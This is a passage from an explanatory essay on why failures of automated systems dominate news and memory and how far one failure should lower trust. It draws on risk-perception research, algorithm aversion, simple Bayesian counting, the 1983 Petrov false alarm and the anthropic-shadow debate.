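The content analyses support this distinction only indirectly. They coded tone, topic and risk, but none counted the articles that described a machine doing its ordinary job correctly. Routine operation is not among the ten largest topics in the European data, but articles about it could be among the many that the software didn't assign to any of those topics. Still, news values give reason to expect few such articles, and it is hard to think what one would contain.

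Favourable coverage of launches doesn't correct the bias described earlier. An announcement isn't a decision that a machine got right or wrong, so it counts as neither a success nor a failure in the formula. A reader who has seen twenty enthusiastic articles about robotaxis and two about crashes has learned what companies hope to do and that at least two trips went badly, but nothing about the other trips. She could expect too much of next year's cars and still underrate the ones already on the road.

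Routine operation can become news when someone turns it into an event, such as the release of a study. One of the smaller peaks in the European data, on 18 June 2024, included reports of research that found self-driving cars generally safer than human drivers, except when turning or in poor light. The value of such comparisons depends on how researchers count the miles and the crashes. The study made news by adding up thousands of trips that were too uneventful to report individually. Publishing regular totals might therefore be a more realistic remedy than asking editors to print more good news, although later totals will be less newsworthy than the first.

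### The year-2000 problem

The largest story in the "glitch" archive is Y2K, a failure that mostly didn't happen. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900. Organisations spent years finding and repairing such code, and some people feared that banks, power stations and aircraft would stop working at midnight on 31 December 1999. Ko and colleagues found 17,193 articles about the aftermath, nearly five times as many as for the next largest story, and noted that the defect "famously had few notable consequences".

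These articles covered industries that had no trouble as well as those that did. Correct operation became news because so many people had expected a failure on a particular date. The same computers worked just as well on 1 February 2000, but this drew no interest because the deadline had passed.

Ko and colleagues found a much smaller group of 1,745 articles about the preparations and fears. Their search missed most articles about the "Y2K bug" or "millennium bug" because those articles didn't contain the word "glitch", so the smaller number isn't evidence that the press neglected the preparations and fears.

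The quiet January doesn't show that the danger was slight, although many people came to remember the whole affair as a false scare. There would have been few failures if the danger was slight, but also if it was real and the repairs were thorough. The absence of disasters is strong evidence only against a third possibility, that the danger was great and the repairs inadequate. Wald's analyst faced a similar ambiguity when part of a returning plane had no holes, because that part might rarely have been hit, or planes hit there might not have returned.

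The scarcity of reported failures doesn't show that the repairs averted a catastrophe either. Everyone who had sold or ordered repairs had a reason to believe they did, and no number of newspaper articles about working cash machines could show whether that belief was true.

The repair work would provide better evidence. Programmers could set a test machine's clock forward to January 2000, run the old software and record what broke. Those records would show how many faults existed and how serious they were, including those that never affected a customer. Comparing organisations that made repairs with similar ones that didn't would also help, but an organisation might have skipped the work because it had little to lose, or been protected by a software supplier's update without doing anything itself.

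Most prevention attracts even less attention than the year-2000 repairs, which had a worldwide deadline, so people at least knew there was something to argue about. When a programmer finds a dangerous fault and fixes it before anyone runs the program, nobody is waiting on a known date to see whether the failure happens. The repair may survive as a line in a list of software changes, but someone reading the news later will have no reason to look for it.

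## Why are failures remembered, and how far should one failure lower trust?

Editors choose which decisions by automated systems to report, and people then remember only some of those reports. Someone who wonders how often fraud filters freeze cards by mistake will probably think of examples she has heard about rather than look for statistics. If several come to mind quickly, she will conclude that it happens a lot.

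The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this habit in 1973 and called it the availability heuristic. People judge how frequent something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples. This often works, because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. But a recent disaster or a frightening film can also make an event easy to recall. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of earthquake insurance, which sells well just after an earthquake and then less and less as memories fade.

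### Judging causes of death

The best-known evidence comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), in which Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people about 41 causes of death for which official American figures existed. In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters chose the more common cause in each of 106 pairs and wrote down how many times more common it was.

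Most people correctly chose the more common cause of death when it was at least twice as common as the other, but some errors were large. Stroke killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students chose stroke, and the students' average estimate was that accidents were 25 times as common. More than half of the students thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many.

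To check whether people are just bad at comparing large numbers, the researchers ran the same task with occupations and with English words ("the" is far more common in print than "cork"). People did better with occupations than with causes of death, and better still with words. One explanation is that we read thousands of words a day but encounter few deaths, and those we hear about are not a fair sample.

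In a third experiment, participants estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. One group knew from the instructions that road accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year. These are some of its average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers):

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
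| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, so their estimates covered a much narrower range than the real figures. They also overestimated or underestimated some causes relative to others of similar frequency. This group's figure for homicide was less than half the true one, though homicide is often cited as a cause that people overestimate. They did overestimate it relative to diabetes, thinking it killed four times as many people when it killed half as many.

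Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that the second kind of error arose because dramatic deaths are more memorable and get more publicity. People couldn't correct for these influences even when the researchers told them to. In a follow-up with two newspapers on opposite coasts, people's estimates were closely related to the number of deaths each newspaper reported from each cause, even after adjusting for the actual number of deaths (partial correlations of 0.89 and 0.85). Slovic and colleagues warn that people's views could also influence the coverage, if newspapers print what their readers already think is important.

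### Do people really believe what the news shows them?

Textbooks have repeated this account for decades, but part of it has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched 816 articles that cited the 1978 study and asked other researchers for unpublished data. He found only two later studies that had measured both news coverage and people's estimates for most of the same causes. One was German and the other Swiss, and he had co-authored both.

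Pachur ranked causes of death by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates, and compared the rankings. In all three countries, the media ranked dramatic causes too high and undramatic ones too low, much as American news outlets did in 2023. The American participants of 1978 made the same mistake in their estimates, though the evidence for it was only moderate. The German and Swiss participants did not. Combining the three studies gave moderate evidence that there is no difference in how people misjudge dramatic and undramatic causes. Most of the other studies that had collected only estimates also showed no such difference.

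The estimates did follow the number of cases people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. People were still relying on examples that came to mind, but they seem to have given more weight to those from their own lives and discounted those from television. This was sensible, because the cases in people's own circles matched the real ranking of causes at least as well as media coverage did.

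Three studies are not many, and comparing ranks can miss errors in the size of an estimate. Still, the claim that news coverage distorts people's estimates of frequency is clearly less well supported than is commonly believed.

It is hard to say what this means for automated systems, because nobody in these studies judged a machine. Most people have relatives who have been ill, but few know anyone who has worked in a missile warning centre. If people prefer personal examples when they have them, news stories may matter most for systems they never encounter. A bank customer has her own experience of the fraud filter, but may not think of a hundred approved purchases as a hundred correct decisions.

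Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment about cars that won't start, which suggests that people don't easily notice what is missing. Participants saw a diagram of possible causes, such as battery or fuel problems, and estimated the share of failures due to each. Those who saw the full diagram gave about 8% to "all other problems". A second group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Their figure for "all other problems" should have been about 47% to cover the missing branches, but it was only twice the first group's. Car mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did little better. The diagram left out failures rather than successes, but a reader whose news contains no routine successes may be just as unlikely to allow for them.

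### The asymmetry principle

In 1993, the psychologist Paul Slovic proposed what he called the asymmetry principle, that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. His evidence came from a survey about a fictitious nuclear power plant in each participant's community. Slovic (1998) explains in *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* that participants read 45 hypothetical news events and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management, treating each event as though it were the only one.

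In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, Eiser and White (2006) re-analysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. On average, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records and employees drunk on the job lowered trust most. Giving a local board the power to close the plant raised it most, and a year without problems was among the least effective pieces of good news.

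Two of the milder items are particularly relevant to automated systems. Trust fell slightly when staff brought a serious accident under control, although this could equally have counted in the plant's favour. Trust also fell after an accident at a plant in another state, for which these managers were not responsible.

Slovic's explanation resembles the problem of the missing denominator. Bad news is usually a definite incident, such as an accident or a lie, whereas good performance is hard to divide into events. He asked how many positive events there are in a day of safe operation, and without an answer it is hard to know how much credit the day deserves.

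Some of the asymmetry, however, could arise even if people gave bad news no special weight, because they learn more from it. People already expect a nuclear plant to follow regulations, so they learn little from hearing that it does. News of falsified records is a surprise, and it also casts doubt on every other reassuring report from the same plant.

### Where the asymmetry weakens

Most later studies tested whether the asymmetry depends on what people thought beforehand. Slovic's participants were judging nuclear power, which many people already feared, so bad news about it also matched what they believed.

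*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys, one on the nuclear industry and one on the food industry, in which both the type of news and earlier trust affected people's trust. People who distrusted an industry at the start trusted it less than others did after both bad and good news. In the nuclear survey, they considered bad news more informative than good news.

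Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Negative events again affected trust more than positive ones did. But many people there were already hostile to such food, so this result alone can't separate the effect of bad news from that of news confirming an existing opinion.

White and Eiser (2005) followed up Slovic's findings in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, and described the experiment in a working paper the following year. They wrote descriptions of six good and six bad events and told participants that these had happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news lowered trust in the nuclear industry by more than good news raised it, but the reverse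 was true for pharmaceuticals.

Real accidents fit this pattern too. Eiser had sent out a survey on nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and he and his colleagues contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones very well. Slovic and colleagues noted that some people took the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania as proof that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others became surer that the safety systems worked.

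Eiser and White also distinguished single events from policies, such as careful training for all employees. In an experiment designed to test this, they measured changes in trust on a scale of up to 3 points in either direction:

| | Good news raised trust by | Bad news lowered trust by |
|---|---|---|
| Single event | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| Policy | 1.69 | 1.68 |

Bad events had almost twice as much effect on trust as good ones, but this difference disappeared for policies. A policy covers many occasions, so a good one may get credit that individual good events do not. If this carries over to machines, a company might gain more trust by publishing how it tests every new version of its software than by describing one impressive success.

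The kind of error also matters. In another experiment, Eiser and White described nuclear managers who had judged correctly or wrongly whether there was a danger, and who had either told the public or kept quiet. Trust rose more when managers openly admitted a false alarm than when they detected and announced a real danger. It fell heavily only when they missed a danger and hid it, and much less when they admitted the miss.

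These were single, harmless false alarms. Eiser and White expect repeated ones to do harm, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf, and the tornado casualty data described earlier are consistent with this. Eiser and White also doubt that people would forgive a false alarm that led police to shoot an innocent suspect.

The principle holds in a narrower form, which is that a single bad event usually changes trust more than a single good one, especially when people are already suspicious. *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations* (Conchie and Burns, 2008) reports results consistent with this among 393 student nurses asked about risks at work, so the effect is not limited to unpopular technologies. But people can keep the trust they already have after bad news, and they can gain trust from good news if it covers more than one occasion. Nearly all of this evidence comes from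 questionnaires about imaginary events, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

### When the one that errs is a machine

People may judge machines by a different standard from managers and industries, because they often expect machines to be nearly perfect. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked participants to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid. Participants trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation restored trust even in aids that didn't deserve it.

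The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its experiments, participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would later perform. They had to choose between forecasts by a statistical model and forecasts by a person, who was sometimes the participant. Before choosing, each participant saw the performance of the model, the person, both or neither.

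The model was more accurate than the people, but participants who had seen it make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. This was true even of many who had seen the model do better than the person. Participants lost much less confidence in a person after seeing that person err. They thought people were better than models at learning from mistakes, which would make a human error seem easier to forgive.

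This is a clearer mistake than any in the nuclear surveys, where nobody could say how much trust the fictitious managers deserved. The participants had to rely on either the model or a person, and both would make errors. After seeing the model make a mistake, they had good reason to expect more, but not to prefer a person whose mistakes were larger.

Other experiments seem to show the reverse. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to estimate quantities, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then let them revise their answers after receiving advice. People changed their answers more when they believed the advice came from an algorithm than when they believed the same advice came from other people. The preference was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm's answer and their own. National security professionals gave the algorithm less weight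 than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because participants in the later experiments had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. People appear to start with considerable confidence in algorithms and to lose it quickly when an algorithm errs. Someone who learns about a system through its reported failures is more like the participants in the 2015 study, except that they also saw the algorithm's correct forecasts. They lost confidence anyway, so publishing complete records may not be enough to prevent algorithm aversion.

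In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The adjustments did not have to improve the forecasts to have this effect. Having some control may have made the errors easier to accept.

### Blaming other systems for one system's failure

A failure can also lower trust in systems that had no part in it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments in which 3,724 participants read about errors in public services such as the allocation of government benefits. After reading about an algorithm's error, participants expected more failures from another algorithm. An official's error had a smaller effect on what they expected of another official. The researchers attributed the difference to a belief that AI systems are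 more alike than people are.

*The AI Double Standard*, by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, studied immoral behaviour rather than mistakes. In the first experiment, with 720 participants, an assistant that was either a chatbot or a human acted immorally. Participants then thought worse of that assistant and of all assistants of the same kind, and this spillover did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans. In the second, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name, and the researchers described it as an AI or a human. This time, only the AI's behaviour affected opinions of the rest of its group. Only the second experiment therefore supports the double standard in the title.

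This spillover also affects human professions. Eiser and White found that when a doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, participants lost trust in that doctor and, to a smaller extent, in doctors generally. Spillover is probably an ordinary part of how people judge members of a group, and it may be stronger for AI because people know less about how AI systems differ from one another.

### How much should one failure count?

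People should react more strongly to a reliable system's failures than to its successes, so none of these experiments shows by itself that they are wrong to do so.

Suppose an observer's experience of a system is equivalent to 10,000 trials with 1 failure. A simple way to learn from new cases is to add them to the count:

estimated failure rate = (earlier failures + new failures) / (earlier trials + new trials)

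(This is the rule for the average of a beta distribution, which statisticians often use to describe uncertainty about a rate.) The next case changes the estimate as follows:

| New cases | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One success | 1 in 10,001 | Falls by about 0.01% |
| One failure | 2 in 10,001 | Roughly doubles |
| One failure and 9,999 successes | 2 in 20,000 | None |

A failure moves the observer's estimate of the failure rate 9,999 times as far as a success does. This involves no bias, even though it resembles an extreme version of Slovic's asymmetry. She expects 9,999 successes for every failure, so the small decreases after successes balance the large increase after a failure. If the system is as good as she thinks and she counts every success and failure, her estimate will stay about the same in the long run.

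In the last row, it takes 9,999 successes for the estimate to recover from one failure, so it is reasonable for trust in a reliable system to fall quickly and return slowly. It is a mistake, though, to lower trust after a failure and then ignore the successes that should restore it.

That mistake can be large. Suppose the system makes another 100,000 decisions and gets the expected 10 wrong. An observer who counts every decision now has 11 failures in 110,000 trials, which is still 1 in 10,000. Another observer hears only about the 10 failures, so she has 11 failures in 10,010 trials, or about 1 in 900. She has given each failure the correct weight, and every report she heard was true, but her estimate is 11 times too high. It will keep rising as she hears about more failures, even if the system's failure rate stays the same.

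She could avoid this without hearing about each success, because a rough count of the decisions would let her add all the successes at once.

How far one failure should lower trust also depends on how much the observer already knows. If her experience is equivalent to 100 failures in a million trials, her estimate of the failure rate is again 1 in 10,000, and one more failure raises it by only 1%. With a new system, she might start from the same estimate because the manufacturer promises that rate, but give the promise no more weight than 100 trials. One failure would then raise her estimate to about 1 in 100. She can therefore be consistent in worrying little about a failure in a system with a long record and being alarmed by an identical failure in a new one.

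People can make the opposite mistake with successes. Slovic and colleagues point out that bad drivers make trip after trip without an accident and take this as proof of their skill. A fatal accident happened only about once in 3.5 million trips, and a person might make 40,000 trips in 50 years of driving. At that rate, a driver has about a 99% chance of making all those trips without a fatal accident, and a driver with twice the average risk has about a 98% chance. A lifetime without a fatal accident hardly distinguishes the two drivers, so a record of successes must be very long to be good evidence of how often rare failures happen.

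Whether to use a system and how closely to supervise it depend on both its failure rate and how much harm each kind of error does.

### When one failure is evidence about other systems

The counting rule assumes that the trials come from one system, or from systems that are alike in the relevant respects. Whether spillover is a mistake depends on whether this assumption holds.

Suppose two banks use identical copies of a fraud filter. If the filter misreads a foreign currency and freezes a traveller's card at one bank, it will do the same at the other for a customer with the same purchases. The first bank's failure therefore reveals a fault in the second bank's filter, even though none of the second bank's customers has complained. Human errors don't usually carry over like this, because two clerks with the same training will still differ in attention and judgement.

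If the second bank wrote its own filter and trained it on its own data, it learns much less from the failure, though it still learns that foreign currencies are easy to get wrong and worth testing. Many real cases fall between these two, because systems from different companies may share a component, training data or a testing method. The participants in *Algorithmic Transference* therefore had some reason to think that algorithms resemble one another more than officials do, but they would be wrong to assume a resemblance without knowing whether the systems had anything in common.

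How far a failure should lower trust also depends on its cause. A design fault is present in every copy of a machine, but a worn-out part may affect only one. The false alarms of June 1980 came from a failed chip, and NORAD could learn little from it about whether other chips were about to fail. The failure did expose a weakness in the design of the test messages, which every copy of the equipment would have shared.

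Shared faults are especially dangerous in backup systems. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when supposedly independent safeguards fail for the same reason, and Slovic and colleagues mention that such failures are difficult to allow for in estimates of nuclear risk. Comparing three copies of one program won't reveal a design fault, because all three will give the same wrong answer. In 1980, by contrast, officers could check the displays against the sensors.

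If a failure counts against every copy of a system, the successes of every copy must count too. If a thousand banks use the same fraud filter, one bank's wrongly frozen card must be counted alongside the correct decisions at the other 999. Once the supplier corrects the fault, both the old failure and the old successes become weaker evidence about the new version.

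## What does the Petrov false alarm of 1983 show about human supervision?

The most famous case of a person catching an automated system's error happened in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. A satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the report was false. Many people believe he prevented a nuclear war, and cite him to show why machines need human supervision.

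### What Petrov saw and did

Petrov was in charge of Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow where staff monitored the Oko early-warning satellites. Most details of the incident come from interviews he gave years later. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he describes a siren, a red screen with the word "launch", and an alert whose reliability was listed as "highest". The system then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike".

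He had several reasons for doubt:

- Five missiles made little sense as a first strike. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Petrov had heard repeatedly that an American attack would be massive.
- The system had entered service only the year before, and he knew it had flaws. Chatham House, a London research institute on international affairs, reports that he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer.
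- The alert had supposedly passed 28 or 29 separate checks, and he wasn't sure this was possible under the circumstances.
- Staff who watched for missiles by other means had seen none.

The lack of missiles on ground radar was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds, because Soviet ground radars couldn't see over the horizon and would have shown nothing in the first minutes even if the missiles were real. Readings from other satellites also matched the warning, according to Chatham House.

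Petrov reached his judgement in less than five minutes and "largely on a guess", according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He later put the odds at 50-50. He telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. (The introduction to the BBC's article says he decided not to report the launches, but his own account later in the article describes the call.) After 23 minutes without an explosion, he knew he had been right.

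The satellites had registered sunlight as missile launches. They viewed the American missile fields at a glancing angle, and that night the sun, a satellite and the fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much light as possible. PBS suggests this may have been the first such alignment since the system began operating. According to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, a program that should have filtered out reflections failed.

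### The case for keeping a person in charge

Chatham House concludes from the incident that people must keep oversight of nuclear command as states automate more of it, including with AI. The argument for this is strong because the computer gave the false alarm its highest confidence level, so a rule to consult a person only in doubtful cases would not have caught the error. Checking other satellites of the same kind did not expose it either. Petrov could correct the computer because he knew things its program didn't take into account, such as how a country would probably begin a nuclear war.

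An engineer could now add a rule about the number of missiles. Chatham House accepts this, but doubts that programmers can foresee every condition a system will meet. Even reflected sunlight, which the designers had foreseen and written a filter for, caused a false alarm.

The argument is stronger for nuclear warnings because a missile launch, unlike a frozen bank card, can't be reversed. Even a small chance that a person will catch a false warning may therefore matter a great deal. Defense Secretary Harold Brown relied on much the same idea after the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The National Security Archive reports that he told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable, but that "human safeguards" would stop them from getting out of control.

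### From secrecy to Petrov Day

Petrov's superiors praised him at first and then reprimanded him over mistakes in the logbook. He later explained that decorating him would have meant blaming others for the system, including the eminent scientists who had built it. He kept silent about the incident for ten years, even with his wife. The public learned of it in the 1990s, when his former commander, General Yuri Votintsev, described it in his memoirs.

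Petrov's later honours included an award from the Association of World Citizens in 2004, a ceremony at the United Nations in 2006 and two German prizes in 2012 and 2013. In 2007 he visited a former American missile site, and the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* now commemorates him as "the man who saved the world from nuclear war". *The Man Who Saved the World* is the title of both a 2014 film and a short account by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers. He died in 2017, and his daughter collected a $50,000 Future of Life Award on his behalf the following year. Some people celebrate 26 September as Petrov Day, a custom that grew out of a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI.

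Petrov said that he had only done his job, but that his superiors "were lucky it was me on shift that night".

### Would there have been a war?

Pavel Podvig, who reconstructed the American alarms of June 1980, accepts Petrov's account of the night but doubts that Petrov averted a nuclear war. He argues that the Soviet Union had no policy of launching its missiles as soon as its sensors detected an attack, known as launch on warning, and that its geography would have made such a policy impossible. The popular version of the story depends on that policy. The BBC, for example, states that Soviet protocol called for retaliation.

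Soviet planners had designed their forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever missiles and submarines survived. A warning could lead the leadership to issue a "preliminary command", which enabled the forces to launch but did not order them to. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was also working towards "launch under attack", in which some missiles could leave after the first explosions because an enemy can't hit every target at the same moment. Under either plan, Podvig writes, the Soviet Union would have waited for nuclear detonations on its own territory before launching.

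He also points out that Petrov did not decide what happened next. At least three command centres stood above his: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. The computer sent its alarm up this chain automatically, particularly if it had detected more than one launch. If so, Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors and could only advise them about it. However, Chatham House treats the automatic forwarding as unsettled, and quotes an earlier statement in which Podvig and two colleagues called it only "possible".

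According to Podvig, false alarms "happened all the time", and the Soviet Union apparently had its own accident with a training tape in the 1970s. But the 1983 alarm seems to have been more serious than most, since the defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer afterwards.

The objection about Soviet plans matters most, because it would hold even if every officer in the chain had believed the warning. Extra layers of people offer less protection if they all look at the same satellite data, although ground radar would eventually have contradicted it.

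Podvig nevertheless praises the decision. The designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the data, so it took courage to insist that the computer was wrong. He adds that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept quiet or confirmed the attack, and that Petrov didn't know either. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that someone higher up would certainly have recognised the alarm as false.

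In a later alarm, in January 1995, Russian radars detected a large research rocket off the coast of Norway that looked like the start of an American attack. Kimball writes that President Boris Yeltsin reported that he had activated Russia's mobile nuclear command system in response. The rocket was real and the country had changed a great deal since 1983, but the lower levels evidently didn't always stop an alarm before it reached the top. Russia did not launch missiles, as Podvig would expect.

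### How the alarm could have fed escalation

Other analysts worry about how frightened leaders might have responded to a confirmed warning. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a period of high tension when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Soviet intelligence had spent two years looking for signs of an American first strike. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), thousands of Soviet warheads were ready for use at short notice when the arsenal was at its peak.

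Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought Soviet leaders would have decided to retaliate if they had heard of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to respond. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, saw a danger that they would strike first. Chatham House focuses on the preliminary command, which would have prepared the whole chain for a launch order.

Blair and Podvig disagree partly because Podvig relies on evidence about plans and equipment, while Blair was judging how people would behave under pressure, and people don't always follow plans. Chatham House agrees with Podvig on the plans. A confirmed warning therefore seems unlikely to have started a nuclear war immediately, but it could still have made a dangerous autumn worse.

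If Podvig is right, Petrov's decision was also less risky than it looks. If the missiles had been real, his mistake would have given Soviet forces less time to prepare, but they could still have retaliated after the first explosions. Confirming a false alarm could only have added to the danger. The Soviet ability to retaliate later therefore makes his decision look wiser, even though it weakens the claim that he saved the world.

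These arguments about 1983 are less reassuring about the present because, according to Kimball, U.S. and Russian leaders both keep the option of retaliating before anyone has confirmed a nuclear explosion on their territory.

### Which overrides people remember

Petrov is considered a model of good judgement because the alarm turned out to be false. If the missiles had been real, the same telephone call, made for the same reasons, would have been a terrible mistake. The officer who made it would not have a day named after him, and too few people might have survived to remember him.

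The Petrov story is poor evidence of how often people are right to override a machine, because people may remember correct overrides more often than mistaken ones. In an invented example, staff override a system 1,000 times and are right 300 times. If people remember 1 in 10 of the correct overrides and 1 in 100 of the mistaken ones, they will remember 30 correct overrides and 7 mistaken ones. About 81% of the overrides they remember are correct, compared with 30% of all overrides. People may also remember mistaken overrides more often than correct ones, as when a pilot wrongly overrides a working system and the plane crashes.

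No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so every officer who dismissed a warning of such an attack was right. Someone who dismissed every warning without looking at the screen would have a record as good as Petrov's. We therefore can't judge his reasoning by the outcome and have to examine his reasons, most of which seem sound. He thought the odds of a real attack were even, which was probably too pessimistic, since a surprise attack with five missiles was surely much less likely than a fault in a new satellite system.

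A person in Petrov's position can reject a false alarm, but if the system misses a real attack, he has no warning to question. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the system could probably detect a massive attack but was less dependable at detecting small ones. Even an officer with excellent judgement about alarms could not make up for that weakness.

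People also remember some correct overrides much better than others. Hardly anyone could name one of the American officers who rejected the false warnings of June 1980 after checking the sensors and calling other command posts. Petrov's story is much easier to tell because it has a lone officer who defied his instructions. A reader who knows only his story may conclude that safety depends on brave individuals, and overlook the value of a second type of sensor and a telephone line to other command posts.

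Taken at face value, the story casts doubt on human supervision. Petrov believed that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, would have reported an attack. According to Chatham House, he was not due to work that night and was covering for someone who was ill. If he was right about his colleagues, the human check would usually have failed, and it worked this time because of a change to the rota. He was guessing what they would have done, but a supervisor with orders to rely on the computer's readings may add little protection.

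Three weeks earlier, people in the same armed forces had failed to catch a much more harmful error. A Korean airliner had strayed into Soviet airspace, and radar staff apparently confused it with an American surveillance plane whose path it had crossed. The fighter pilot who followed it reported flashing lights, but this did not alarm the people on the ground, and they ordered him to fire. All 269 people on board died. People at each stage could have stopped the attack, as at Serpukhov-15, but neither incident can show how often such people succeed.

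### Histories that nobody could write

Survival also affects which near misses get reported, independently of editors' choices or fame. If a false alarm had ended civilisation, no historian would be left to describe it, so every list of nuclear near misses comes from a world in which people survived them all.

This is an observation selection effect, which *Observer selection effects* defines as a link between some property of a thing and whether an observer is there to see it. For example, if one queue takes twice as long as another and a shopper uses both equally often, she spends two-thirds of her waiting time in the slow one, so she will usually be in the slow queue when she wonders about her luck.

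Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, applied this idea to disasters that could wipe out humanity. ("Anthropic" here means having to do with the existence of observers.) They let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. In their example, P is 50% and Q is 10%. Out of 1,000 worlds like ours:

- 500 have no catastrophe, and all of these still have historians.
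- 500 have a catastrophe, and 50 of these still have historians.

So there are 550 worlds with historians, and only 50 of them, or 1 in 11, have a catastrophe in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. In general:

true chance / share among surviving worlds = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

As Q approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone, because no observer could find one in the past. They call the hidden region of possible histories the "anthropic shadow".

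They were writing mainly about natural hazards, such as asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions, and noted that we can usually learn little from the distant past about dangers that people create. Applying their argument to false alarms therefore extends it.

### Is survival evidence of safety?

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Thomas (2024) argues that this shadow makes essentially no difference to how we should estimate risks. He agrees that long-term survivors' records of past disasters will tend to understate any given danger. But surviving for a long time is also evidence that the danger was low. With a long enough record, he argues, the two effects cancel out, and the frequency of past disasters is a good guide to the true rate.

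Near misses can illustrate the point. Suppose that ten of them occur and that any nuclear war would kill everyone. On one theory, each near miss has a 25% chance of causing a war. On a rival theory, the chance is 1%. Imagine 1,000 worlds of each kind:

| | Chance of war per near miss | Worlds left after ten near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous worlds | 25% | 56 |
| Safer worlds | 1% | 904 |

Historians in all 960 surviving worlds have the same record of ten near misses and no war. The shadow argument is correct that this record is misleading in the dangerous worlds. But 94% of the surviving worlds are of the safer kind. If the two theories seemed equally likely at the start, historians who don't know which kind of world they live in should now strongly favour the theory that it is the safer kind.

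The factor of 5.5 correctly compares a known danger with what survivors' records will probably contain. Someone trying to work out the danger from the records alone shouldn't multiply what she finds by 5.5.

Thomas argues that survivors should count the dead worlds, though a defender of the anthropic shadow might object that survivors could never have found themselves in one. Thomas imagines an observer on Mars who was never in danger. She could have found Earth dead, so when she finds it alive, she will reasonably think that the danger was lower. Thomas holds that a person on Earth who knows the same facts about its history should reach the same conclusion, because what matters is the evidence they have, not whether they could have had different evidence.

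He compares two studies of people on a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians learns nothing from the fact that none of them died young of a heart attack. If the researcher had instead chosen ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Both groups contain only survivors, so whether there is a bias depends on how the people were chosen.

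Thomas's reply seems persuasive, but it relies on a contested philosophical view about how people should treat their own existence as evidence. He expects this part of his argument to remain controversial.

For nuclear war, the shadow is probably weak in any case. A contributor to *nuclear war anthropics*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that a war could destroy the United States, the Soviet Union and several other countries and still leave people elsewhere who could write its history. If the chance that a war would leave historians were 90% instead of 10%, the ratio in the formula would fall from 5.5 to about 1.06.

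In an example from the same discussion, someone puts the chance of war at about 25% for many of the known near misses. With ten of these, the chance of avoiding war every time would be only about 6%. We may have been very lucky, but 25% is more likely to be too high, at least as an average. Podvig reached a similar view of the Petrov incident from Soviet plans and procedures, without arguing from the fact that we survived.

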